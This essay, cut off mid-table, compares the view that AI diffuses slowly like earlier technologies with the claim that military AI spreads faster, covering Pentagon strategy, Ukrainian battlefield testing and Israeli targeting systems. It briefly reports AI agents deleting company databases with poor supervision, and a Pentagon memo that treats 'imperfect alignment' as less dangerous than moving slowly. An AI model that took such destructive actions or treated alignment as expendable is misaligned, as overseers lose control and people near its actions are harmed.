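# Is AI a Normal Technology, and Is Military AI Different? The Debate over How Fast It Spreads

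## What "normal" and "abnormal" mean, and how the debate began

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence will change society much as electricity and the internet did, deeply but over decades, and at a pace that people and institutions largely set. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, proposed it in April 2025 in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They left military AI out. Eleven months later, Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argued in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026) that armed forces work under conditions that weaken the usual constraints on a new technology, so AI spreads faster there than in civilian life. Some researchers respond that armed forces also adopt technology slowly. Others hold that AI will break the historical pattern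 in every sector, civilian as well as military.

The participants often count different things when they speak of AI "spreading", and some of the disagreement disappears once the terms are clear.

### From a new method to a changed profession

Narayanan and Kapoor class AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that has many uses across the economy, keeps improving, and needs complementary changes to deliver its benefits. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how such technologies affect the rise of great powers, gave electricity as an example in an interview with The Wire China. Some of its early uses were in lighting, but the larger productivity gains came much later, when factories electrified and appliances spread. Ding included AI with a "maybe", because it is hard to identify a general-purpose technology before it has had a large effect.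 The evidence so far is indirect. Patents in many fields cite AI patents, and employers in many industries advertise for people who know AI. By both measures, AI looks more general than biotechnology or blockchain.

A new technology moves from laboratory to society in four stages. *Invention* is the development of a new method, such as a way to train a large language model, a system that learns from vast quantities of text and produces text in reply. *Innovation* turns the method into a usable product, such as a program that reads a patient's record and suggests diagnoses the doctor may have missed. *Adoption* is one user's decision to use the product, as when a hospital's director signs the contract. *Diffusion* is the social process by which use spreads, from that one hospital to medicine at large. The stages move at different speeds, so a laboratory may release two better models while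 the hospital is still negotiating over the old one.

How fast AI seems to spread depends heavily on whether one counts institutions or individuals as its users. Scott Alexander, a physician and writer, made this point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the summer of 2025. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a California research group that forecasts very rapid AI progress. A hospital that buys software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, needs long meetings, a large payment, IT experts and training sessions. A doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask whether anything looks wrong without any of these. A hospital may therefore have many doctors who use AI even though it hasn't officially adopted it.

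In a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, by which he means the reorganisation of work around the tool. He gave the example of programmers, who took up coding agents, AI systems that write and test code on instruction, at first for casual experiments and then with more disciplined methods. Adaptation would be a larger change, perhaps with companies making their own software for each team instead of buying it from software firms. Narayanan expects that stage to take decades and thinks it has not really started, even in programming. *Lab vs. Life*, another reply to the 2025 essay, counts changes to organisational structures, laws and norms as part of diffusion. It is clearer to keep that word for the growth of use and to measure reorganisation separately.

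### Why deployment is not diffusion

Deployment means making a capability available to users. Software companies can do this almost instantly, as when one updates its chatbot and hundreds of millions of people get a new feature. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, contrast this with the internet of the 1990s. People waited for PC prices to fall and tried the internet at work or at a friend's house, so they had some practice by the time they got it at home. Even then, the connection was slow and there were few websites to visit. With AI, people get access first and may or may not go on to learn to use the new features. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

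(Military usage adds a trap of its own, because there "deployment" also means sending a system into the field.)

Four measures keep the different claims apart.

| Measure | In a hospital | In an armed force |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Doctors have a login | Personnel have accounts, or units hold the equipment |
| Regular use | Share of doctors who use the tool every week | Share of units that use it in routine operations |
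| Intensity | Hours of use, or share of diagnoses checked with it | Hours of use, or share of targets and plans that pass through it |
| Organisational change | Staffing, training and liability rules built around it | Doctrine, force structure, training and supply built around it |

A large share of a population can use a technology while spending little time on it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of generative AI, which produces text or images. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

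The figures for doctors are further apart still, though they describe roughly the same period. Alexander cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey by the American Medical Association in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. A majority in that survey used AI in some way, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Neither percentage measures how intensively doctors used chatbots or shows whether the chatbot's answer changed a treatment.

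Alexander disputes that hours of use are the right test of importance. He points out that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could take a tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session. He is right that a small share of work hours doesn't necessarily mean a small effect. But his examples don't make access a good measure, since the official still has to open the chatbot and act on the answer.

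### Two meanings of "abnormal"

Sullivan calls military AI abnormal because of the institutions that use it. A company that rushes out a faulty AI tool tends to lose customers and face lawsuits, and outsiders soon find the fault. In armed forces, he argues, rivalry with an enemy rewards early use, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking results. Much of the harm from failure is also externalised, meaning that it falls on people other than those who chose the technology, such as taxpayers or civilians near a strike. This argument does not require the software itself to be special, so the same language model could be a normal technology in an insurance office and an abnormal one in a targeting cell.

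Alexander means the capabilities of the technology. Older statistical tools did one job, and few people could have installed or understood them without help. A language model is so general, and in some ways so much like a person, that people can start using it in their existing work almost at once, as a lawyer might consult a paralegal. The AI Futures Project also expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to begin within two to ten years. If that happens, which institution adopts AI will matter much less.

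Either claim could be true without the other. Armed forces might take up existing AI tools faster than hospitals do even if AI stopped improving. AI might also spread through armed forces faster than any earlier technology, even if those forces faced lawsuits and full publicity. Testing Sullivan's claim requires comparing similar tools in military and civilian hands, while testing Alexander's requires comparing AI with earlier technologies in the same kind of workplace.

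Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal" is not quite the opposite of either man's "abnormal". In their 2025 guide, they ask people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, whose social effects were often large and hard to foresee, and they say explicitly that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal kinds. They write that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the title, but it would not have signalled their disagreement with those who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Their central claim is that benefits and harms arise when people use AI, far downstream of the laboratory, and that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, where a better design cannot remove them.

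Sullivan agrees that outside limits govern how fast AI spreads but says that armed forces face fewer of them, so his argument is a special case within Narayanan and Kapoor's framework. Alexander's argument does not fit that framework, because he doubts that the limits will hold against sufficiently capable AI.

### The sentence about military AI

The exclusion that Sullivan picked up is a single sentence in the essay's discussion of arms races. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they "explicitly exclude military AI from our analysis" because of its "classified capabilities and unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis", which they consider beyond the essay's scope. They also argue that the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI is nuclear power, which set off no arms race, rather than nuclear weapons. They mention military AI once more there, in a parenthesis that makes an exception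 for its risks, which they call an area of concern but do not consider.

Sullivan presents this as an explicit recognition that military AI is an exception, but the wording supports less than that. Narayanan and Kapoor say the subject needs separate study but do not predict what it would find. The "unique dynamics" could speed up adoption or slow it down. The sentence also appears in a passage about competitors who deploy AI without enough oversight, some distance from the part of the essay that sets out the timescale of decades.

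"Military AI" covers both decision-support systems, which sort intelligence or propose targets and plans to a human who decides, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Evidence that decision-support systems are spreading quickly does not show that autonomous weapons are too.

### The debate from April 2025 to late 2026

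Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents surpass people at virtually every task within two years and the United States and China enter an arms race. The timing was a coincidence, but commentators soon paired the two works. Ethan Zuckerman did so in a June 2025 Prospect article, *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird*, which calls AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Alexander replied that summer.

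Narayanan and Kapoor published their guide on 9 September. They declined to rebut Alexander point by point because, they said, the two sides did not even agree on what they disagreed about. Alexander sees recursive self-improvement as the crux. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed it, because they think the obstacles outside the laboratory would remain. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Armed forces played a small part in this exchange, although Alexander named the military, government and the AI laboratories as the three adopters that matter most.

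Two events advanced the debate over military AI. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a national security risk because of restrictions the company had placed on its military contract. Less than 24 hours later, US forces reportedly used Claude as they began operations in Iran. Sullivan opened his 12 March article with these events. In April, Frazier and Sullivan (2026) discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws* whether existing law and policy could keep pace.

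Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, presented a contrary picture of the military on 10 August 2026. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) identifies eight kinds of barrier. He expects the military generally to adopt AI slowly unless policy and culture change, especially while no catastrophic threat is imminent. He builds on the work of Ding and of Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose term "adoption capacity" refers to the money and organisational change a military needs to take up an innovation.

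Steckler and Sullivan both write about Iran. Sullivan takes Claude's role there as a sign of how far AI has entered military operations. Steckler grants that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes but denies that it fundamentally changed how America fights. These claims are compatible because Sullivan's concerns how intensively AI is used in a particular task, while Steckler's concerns organisational change.

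The wider debate continued alongside the military one. In May, Thompson (2026) wrote in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the question was whether AI is normal. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay from the same year, covered much of the same material as Alexander with newer evidence. In October, Narayanan made his case again on The Ezra Klein Show, in *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

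### Four positions and what divides them

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades because people and organisations change slowly. Sullivan does not dispute this for civilian life but treats armed forces as an exception because of rivalry, externalised costs and secrecy. Steckler expects armed forces to be slow too, held back by their culture, procurement rules, factories and testing needs. Alexander and the AI Futures Project expect AI to spread rapidly in every sector because of what it can do.

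They disagree partly about facts, such as how far AI use has gone in civilian work and in armed forces by the same measure, and whether more capable AI will overcome the obstacles that have slowed other technologies. They also dispute whether rivalry, externalised costs and secrecy lead armed forces to reorganise sooner or mainly to buy AI sooner. Another disagreement is about which adopters to look at. Alexander thinks the most aggressive ones set the pace, and if he is right, the average hospital or battalion is a poor guide to what is coming.

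## The case that AI spreads like earlier general-purpose technologies

If AI helps or harms people only once they use it, the pace of change depends on every stage between the laboratory and the user. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage limits how fast that change can happen. Most of these limits come from people, organisations and the physical world, so a better model does not remove them. They say the argument would hold even if progress in AI methods could speed up arbitrarily. They present change over decades as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

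Narayanan's slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, match each stage to a way of measuring it and to the things that slow it down.

| Stage | Example from programming | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the tool helps professionals | Last-mile work; capability running ahead of reliability |
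| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Software made for each person or team | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Herding, the tendency of researchers to crowd into the same methods, matters least to the argument. For decades AI researchers neglected neural networks, which now underlie almost the whole field. The 2025 essay cites a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers publish a great many. But Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow effects even without herding, because they put the main delays further down the table.

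### Safety and learning by doing

For tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, Narayanan and Kapoor stress safety more than any other limit on AI's spread. They and their colleagues had compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these still use regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor think a major reason is that it is hard to foresee how a more complex model will fail in real use.

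One example is a tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, which sells hospital record systems. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in the old records used for testing, this input partly gave away the answer. On the ward, the tool was supposed to warn doctors before they recognized sepsis, when they had not yet prescribed antibiotics for it.

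The case shows why complex models are hard to validate, but it is weaker evidence that safety concerns slow adoption. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the tool on hospital patients in 2021 and described it as "widely implemented" in their study's title, so many hospitals had bought it before outsiders found the fault. Epic overhauled the algorithm the following year. Safety concerns led to a correction only after adoption, and that correction depended on independent researchers who could access patient records and publish their findings. The list of 50 uses is not conclusive either. Agencies may keep using regression because it is cheap and easy to explain in court, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the reasons for the lag need more study.

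Some products improve only through use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human within hours. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, producing better data that improved the software further. This loop took more than two decades because a driving error, unlike a lost chess game, can kill someone, so developers could expand their trials only a little at a time. The limit applies where errors do serious harm and simulation is poor. It matters less for a task like writing code, where a computer can run the result and check much of it immediately.

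A system can also be capable without being dependable. Suppose an AI agent completes 70% of its tasks. If it always succeeds at the same 70%, a company can give it those tasks and assign the rest to people. If it has a 30% chance of failing at any task, someone has to check all its work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that none of the agent benchmarks his Princeton team examined distinguished between these cases. The team measured consistency separately, along with how well agents handle small changes in their surroundings, whether they detect their own failures, and whether users can recover from those failures. Among models that three leading companies released over roughly two years, accuracy rose steeply while reliability gained only five or ten percentage points.

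That finding helps explain why companies hesitate to let agents work alone, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the limits lie outside the model. Unreliability is a property of the AI system that developers can work on, and Narayanan himself hopes it will keep falling.

### Tacit knowledge and reorganisation

Much of what people in an organisation know is never written down. An experienced claims handler knows which garages pad their invoices and which colleague to ring about a strange case. AI developers can't train a model on knowledge that nobody has recorded, so the model has to learn it in use, one sector at a time and sometimes one firm at a time. Privacy law and wariness about giving sensitive data to AI companies then keep what is learned in one place from being used elsewhere.

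AI is also entering a world already full of software. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that earlier technologies have produced most of the easy gains, so the step AI speeds up is rarely the one holding the work back. The remaining obstacles are often regulations or institutions that nobody has managed to reform. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

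Reorganisation is the slowest stage. The main evidence is the economic historian Paul David's 1990 account of how factories adopted electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts, gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one and changed nothing else, and they gained little. But electric power could go wherever it was needed, so machines no longer had to be crowded around a central shaft. The big gains came once owners laid out the floor to follow the production line. They also had to change their buildings, give workers more autonomy, and hire and train people differently, and they learned how by trial and error across many industries. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity statistics.

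Narayanan compares the failed engine swap to today's talk of AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers. The comparison is good, but the figure of 40 years is harder to apply to AI. Part of that delay came from buildings and machinery, and an insurance office that adopts AI does not need a new building. It does still need to retrain staff, write new job descriptions and go through experiments that fail. We can't tell from the history of electricity how much of the 40 years those took.

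### Software engineering as a test case

Software engineering would be the most likely profession to skip the slow stages, because programmers took up AI early, the tools work best there, and few regulations stand in the way. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) therefore used it to test their thesis in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They divide the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, integration and taking responsibility for the result. AI has shortened the second part. The other two remain, because someone still has to find out what users need and understand the code well enough to be responsible for it.

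The best evidence for this view is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With AI agents, the developers wrote about eight times as many lines of code but published only 30% more releases.

These numbers can both be right. Narayanan estimates that execution was perhaps a third of the job. If AI made that third instantaneous, the other two thirds would still take as long as before, so a team could produce at most 1.5 times as much. That ceiling depends heavily on the estimate. A 2019 paper that the essay cites found that developers spent anywhere from 9% to 61% of their time coding, depending on the study, which would put the ceiling anywhere from 1.1 times to about 2.6 times. Output can rise past the ceiling only if the deciding and delivering also change.

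The main dispute is over whether AI will take over those parts too. Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons to think it won't. Once AI can make a particular decision well, every competitor can automate it cheaply, and human effort moves to harder decisions. People can also use norms, law and policy to keep humans accountable for what they release. A clinical trial takes years however clever the drug's designer is, but this second limit lasts only as long as people keep choosing it. A firm that expects to lose to a less careful rival may stop holding humans accountable.

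### When firms race to cut safety

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that races to the bottom on safety are common in industrial history. Their examples include American garment factories that skimped on fire safety, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and early aviation. In each case, companies could shift the consequences of poor safety onto someone else. Passengers can't inspect a steamboat's boiler, so a line that spends money on a sound one has to charge more but doesn't attract more passengers. Its rivals undercut it until it spends less on safety too.

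Regulation ends the race by making companies bear the cost, so that a cheap boiler becomes more expensive for its owner than a good one and careful operators have the advantage. Governments can set standards and inspect, make firms liable for harm they cause, or require labels and certificates that show buyers what they are getting.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars, where they believe that differences in safety caused differences in success. Waymo expanded cautiously, volunteered information about its performance and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse results. Regulators revoked its licence, it fell behind Waymo, and its owner General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla also moved fast, and when "AI as Normal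 Technology" appeared in April 2025, the company was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny whose final cost was still unknown. The link between safety and success is clear for Cruise, because a company can't run a taxi service without a licence. But four companies are a small sample, and they also differed in money and technology.

By contrast, neither the market nor regulators did much to restrain social media algorithms, which critics blame for many social ills. These algorithms, which choose what appears in a feed, are a kind of AI, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on them more heavily. The essay offers two explanations for the lack of restraint. First, when a car crashes, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still can't agree on how feeds affect teenagers. Second, transport has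 had more than a century to build up its standards, and in the early decades of the car people didn't hold manufacturers responsible for safety either.

So the theory predicts that careful firms win where someone can trace the harm to the product and an authority can make the producer pay, but not that they always win. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

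"AI as Normal Technology" argues that countries have little reason to race over civilian AI. If a government lets hospitals or banks use AI recklessly, most of the resulting accidents harm its own citizens. The paper therefore compares civilian AI with nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons. States raced to build weapons, but no state raced to build unsafe reactors, because its own people would have had to live beside them. Fear of accidents led to a backlash that held the nuclear power industry back in many countries. The analogy isn't perfect, since fallout from Chernobyl crossed many borders, but the country that built the reactor suffered the worst of the disaster.

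Narayanan and Kapoor's argument covers accidents with AI, not cyberattacks on other countries. They allow that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win, but they saw no sign of this in April 2025. In their view, the United States and China were competing to build the best models, and neither was rushing to use them carelessly.

### What would count against the argument

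In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor report that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological", and they don't object. They call it a very weak claim that needs stating only because people who expect superintelligence reject it. That description fits part of the thesis. Hardly anyone would deny that AI must be used before it can change the economy, and this would be true even if AI reorganised every office by 2030. But the thesis also includes the claims that diffusion takes decades and that better models shorten it only a little, both of which could turn out to be false.

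News from AI laboratories can't refute the thesis, and the guide advises readers not to abandon it because of a breakthrough or adopt it because a model such as GPT-5 disappoints them. A slow start doesn't prove much either, because only 20 months have passed since the essay appeared. Gradual change over decades and sudden change in 2030 would look much the same at this point.

Rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks with little human supervision would be the plainest counterexample to the thesis. The 2025 essay reports no sign of this, even where regulation was absent, and names the adoption rate of new applications as a key figure to watch. The same authors' essay on software engineers, published a year later, treats stories of badly supervised agents deleting company databases as rare embarrassments. It also says that society lacks the data to detect a rise in poorly supervised, high-stakes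 use, and ranks this among the most critical gaps. If nobody is measuring such use, the lack of known cases is weak support for the thesis.

Fast reorganisation would also count against the comparison with earlier technologies. If ordinary companies redesigned their jobs around AI within five years and national productivity rose as a result, electricity would have been a poor guide. The first signs would probably appear in software, with releases rising by far more than 30% as AI took over deciding and delivering. The evidence would be especially damaging if these changes followed directly from a better model, with no new training or law in between.

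These tests work only if people agree on the terms beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor discount the survey in which most doctors used AI, because much of that use was mundane. They may well be right, but if every use that spreads quickly is classed as mundane, nothing could contradict the claim about consequential tasks. The phrase "normal technology" raises a similar problem, because they define it as a description of today's AI, a prediction and a prescription. If banks began to let AI approve loans unsupervised, a critic would say that the prediction had failed, and Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the banks had ignored the prescription.

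### Misuse and the missing military case

Thompson had accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs but not their calm about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, separates the two subjects more clearly than their first essay had. Slow diffusion supports their case about the labour market, but their case about misuse rests on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. An attacker, they write, can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, so the slow electrification of factories is no reason to expect misuse of AI to be slow.

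Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to change ordinary work slowly. In his July keynote, Narayanan argued that today's models are already good enough to transform the economy, but that integrating them with existing systems, changing regulation and making other necessary adjustments will take a couple of decades. On this view, there is no single capability for countries to race towards, and he rejected the comparison with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. He added that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, perhaps through AI that improves itself.

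In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in November, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They repeated that human and organisational change will set the pace more than capabilities will. They also listed the speed of diffusion among the subjects that still need evidence.

None of this work addresses the gap Narayanan and Kapoor left on armed forces. In *At a glance*, they list their most important essays up to August 2026, and none is about military AI. The May essay mentions the US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, but only as a worrying example of state control over AI companies.

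An army falls partly on each side of the boundary they drew in May. It is a large organisation that, like a hospital, has to train people and rewrite procedures before it benefits from a new tool. But it also uses technology to harm an opponent, as an attacker does, and some of the harm from its mistakes falls on people who had no say. Their own theory of safety races gives reason for concern here, because it relies on an authority that can hold the user responsible for harm, and no regulator has authority over two states at war. Sullivan's article for Lawfare starts from that difference.

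## The case that military AI is different

In civilian life, whoever adopts a bad tool usually suffers for it. A doctor who acts on faulty AI advice may be liable for the harm, and executives who waste money on software answer to shareholders. Sullivan argues that armed forces face weaker consequences for adopting bad tools, and sometimes even gain by adopting a tool before anyone knows how well it works.

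1. Rivalry rewards early use under uncertainty, because an armed force that waits for proof may meet an enemy that did not wait.
2. Other people pay for many of the failures, among them taxpayers, soldiers and civilians near a strike.
3. Secrecy hides how well the systems perform, so outsiders can't find the faults.
4. The feedback that slows civilian adoption is therefore weak or reversed, and military AI spreads faster and with less oversight.
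5. Rules that depend on this feedback, as many rules for civilian AI do, are likely to fail if governments simply extend them to armed forces.

Rivalry is the only one of the three premises that gives an armed force a reason to adopt AI quickly. Shifted costs and secrecy remove reasons for caution, but that would matter little to a force that did not want to adopt AI.

### Rivalry and the Pentagon's strategy

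The success of a military plan depends partly on what the enemy does, so armed forces prepare for the worst case. Nobody knows how much of an advantage AI will give, so a general has to allow for the possibility that it is large and that the enemy will get it first, whereas the same uncertainty gives a hospital director a reason to wait. Sullivan adds that military procurement rules make it easier to adopt AI quickly, because they allow fast-tracked or classified purchases and experimental use under "urgent needs" authorisations.

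His main evidence is a strategy memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, sent to senior Pentagon leaders on 9 January 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), describes it as one of three coordinated memoranda that Hegseth followed with a speech three days later. The Department of War (2026) calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and tells its leaders to treat moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't define alignment, which in AI research means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

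The memo supports this with specific orders. The department's AI office must get new commercial models to military users within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing suppliers. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. The office must also report monthly on how quickly seven flagship projects deploy their systems. One of these projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it).

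Hegseth's memo lists testing and certification, along with contracting and hiring, as "blockers" to eliminate. This is the most telling detail for Sullivan's argument, because testing and certification are part of what slows civilian adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think the difficulty of proving a system safe is the main thing slowing adoption in civilian uses with serious consequences.

Under the memo, exercises and experiments that make no meaningful use of AI also go to the department's programme evaluators, who may adjust their funding. Sullivan reads this as a penalty for units that adopt AI too slowly. That goes a little further than the text, because a unit could avoid this review by adding AI to its annual exercise without changing its daily work. He also says the order has no equivalent in the private sector. Hegseth's order covers an institution of three million people, while a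 chief executive can tell employees to use AI but other firms remain free to wait.

This is good evidence that the Pentagon's leaders want to adopt AI quickly, but weaker evidence that they are doing so. They would hardly need a board to remove barriers if none remained. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, believes the department has historically under-deployed AI.

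Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, offers some independent support for the claim about speed. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) argues that AI has gone from research to combat in months. Ukrainian developers, for example, have updated Delta, a system that combines drone, satellite and sensor data for commanders, within days while units were fighting with it. Early laser-guided bombs, by contrast, worked well but stayed in limited roles for years because of long testing cycles, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine. But Kreps compares AI with earlier military technology, while Sullivan compares armed forces with civilian institutions, so AI could spread faster than any earlier military technology and still spread more slowly in armed forces than in civilian workplaces.

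### Who pays when a system fails

Sullivan first argues that an armed force can afford to back several competing systems at once because taxpayers cover the cost of failed weapons projects. He cites the Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, and says no business would accept such losses. That is hard to believe of the AI industry, where private companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hegseth's own memo. Sullivan's argument is stronger where failure means injury or death.

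One of his examples is "Test in Ukraine", a programme that Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, launched in July 2025 for foreign arms companies. FBC News' *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025), a Reuters report, describes how a company sends its product to Ukraine, gives some training online, and waits for Ukrainian forces to try it and send back reports. Sullivan quotes the head of Brave1 as saying that "there's no need to wait months for testing permits". If the product fails, the company loses a prototype but still gets a report, and the soldiers who relied on it may be hurt or killed.

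How much risk the companies shift depends on where the trials take place, and accounts differ. Desmarais (2025), in *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine*, wrote that Brave1 would test prototypes on the battlefield. The Defense Post's *Ukraine Invites Foreign Defense Tech Firms to Test Weapons on Battlefield* makes the same claim in its headline but refers to "near-combat conditions" in its text. *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026), a news report reposted on the blog technewsforg33ks, describes tests at a proving ground, after which soldiers suggest changes and some companies receive data from the front. If that is the usual arrangement, most failures happen where they endanger few people.

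Besides AI, the programme takes drones, ammunition and electronic warfare equipment. According to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*, Diehl was the first company to complete a trial, with an uncrewed ground vehicle. Ukraine's government chose to run the programme and gets an early look at weapons it may need, so the risk is external to the foreign company but only partly external to Ukraine. A newer arrangement shifts even less risk, because firms would learn from fighting that has already happened. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reported that up to 12 British defence firms may train AI on Ukrainian battlefield data in a protected system that the data never leaves.

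Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks that June, makes a broader version of Sullivan's complaint. It argues that the battlefield has become a testing ground and that withdrawing a bad system afterwards is not enough, because an attacker must know how a system will behave before using it. Even after a successful trial, data from one conflict can be a poor guide to another.

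### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

In Gaza, the civilians harmed by a mistake had no part in the decision to use the technology. Sullivan gives the example of two Israeli decision-support systems used there, Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) and Lavender. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, describes how they work. Gospel uses hundreds of algorithms to search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks for the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other possible targets. An analyst vets each target, and if it passes, a senior officer adds it to a "target bank". Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Someone's score may rise if they share a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often change their phone number.

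Sullivan writes that tools like these allowed the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) to go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The figures come from an interview that Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, gave to the Israeli news site Ynet (*IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*). The Jewish Press (2024) dates the interview to 30 June 2023, three months before the Hamas attack that began the war Sullivan is discussing. Kochavi was talking about an 11-day operation in May 2021. He credited a Targeting Directorate of "hundreds of officers and soldiers, powered by AI capabilities", and mentioned neither Lavender nor Gospel. He also said the IDF attacked half of the new targets.

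A rate of 100 targets a day would have to last all year to produce 36,500, or 730 times the old annual output of 50. Over 11 days it produces 1,100, which is still 22 times the old annual output. This increase roughly fits a later statement by an Israeli intelligence commander, reported in the Post, that the IDF used data science to hit 450 targets in that operation.

Kochavi had given a much lower estimate in November 2022. According to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’*, he told a conference that the IDF now identified as many targets in "a month or two, depending on the arena" as it used to in a year, a six- to twelvefold rise. Both estimates may be right if one describes a burst in wartime and the other a more typical rate across several fronts. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reported an average of about 150 targets a day in the first weeks of the war that began in October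 2023.

So Sullivan is right that target production rose steeply, but Kochavi's figures don't separate the effect of the software from that of hundreds of additional staff. Kochavi was also a general who championed AI and had once heard a colleague say that it "doesn't win wars".

### How lawful strikes add up

Sullivan's most original point is that even if every one of those targets was lawful, and every strike met the legal limit on civilian harm, the total harm could still grow with the number of targets. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Commanders weigh the two for each attack separately, and nobody adds up the harm across attacks. The IDF told the Guardian that its procedures require an individual assessment for every target.

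The numbers below are invented. Suppose that for a certain kind of target, an army's commanders consider up to three expected civilian deaths proportionate. (Real law sets no such figure, and Germany has said that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible.)

| Invented case | Lawful targets struck | Expected civilian deaths per strike | Does each strike pass? | Total expected civilian deaths |
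|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 50 | 2 | Yes | 100 |
| With more targets | 1,000 | 2 | Yes | 2,000 |
| With more targets and greater precision | 1,000 | 1 | Yes | 1,000 |

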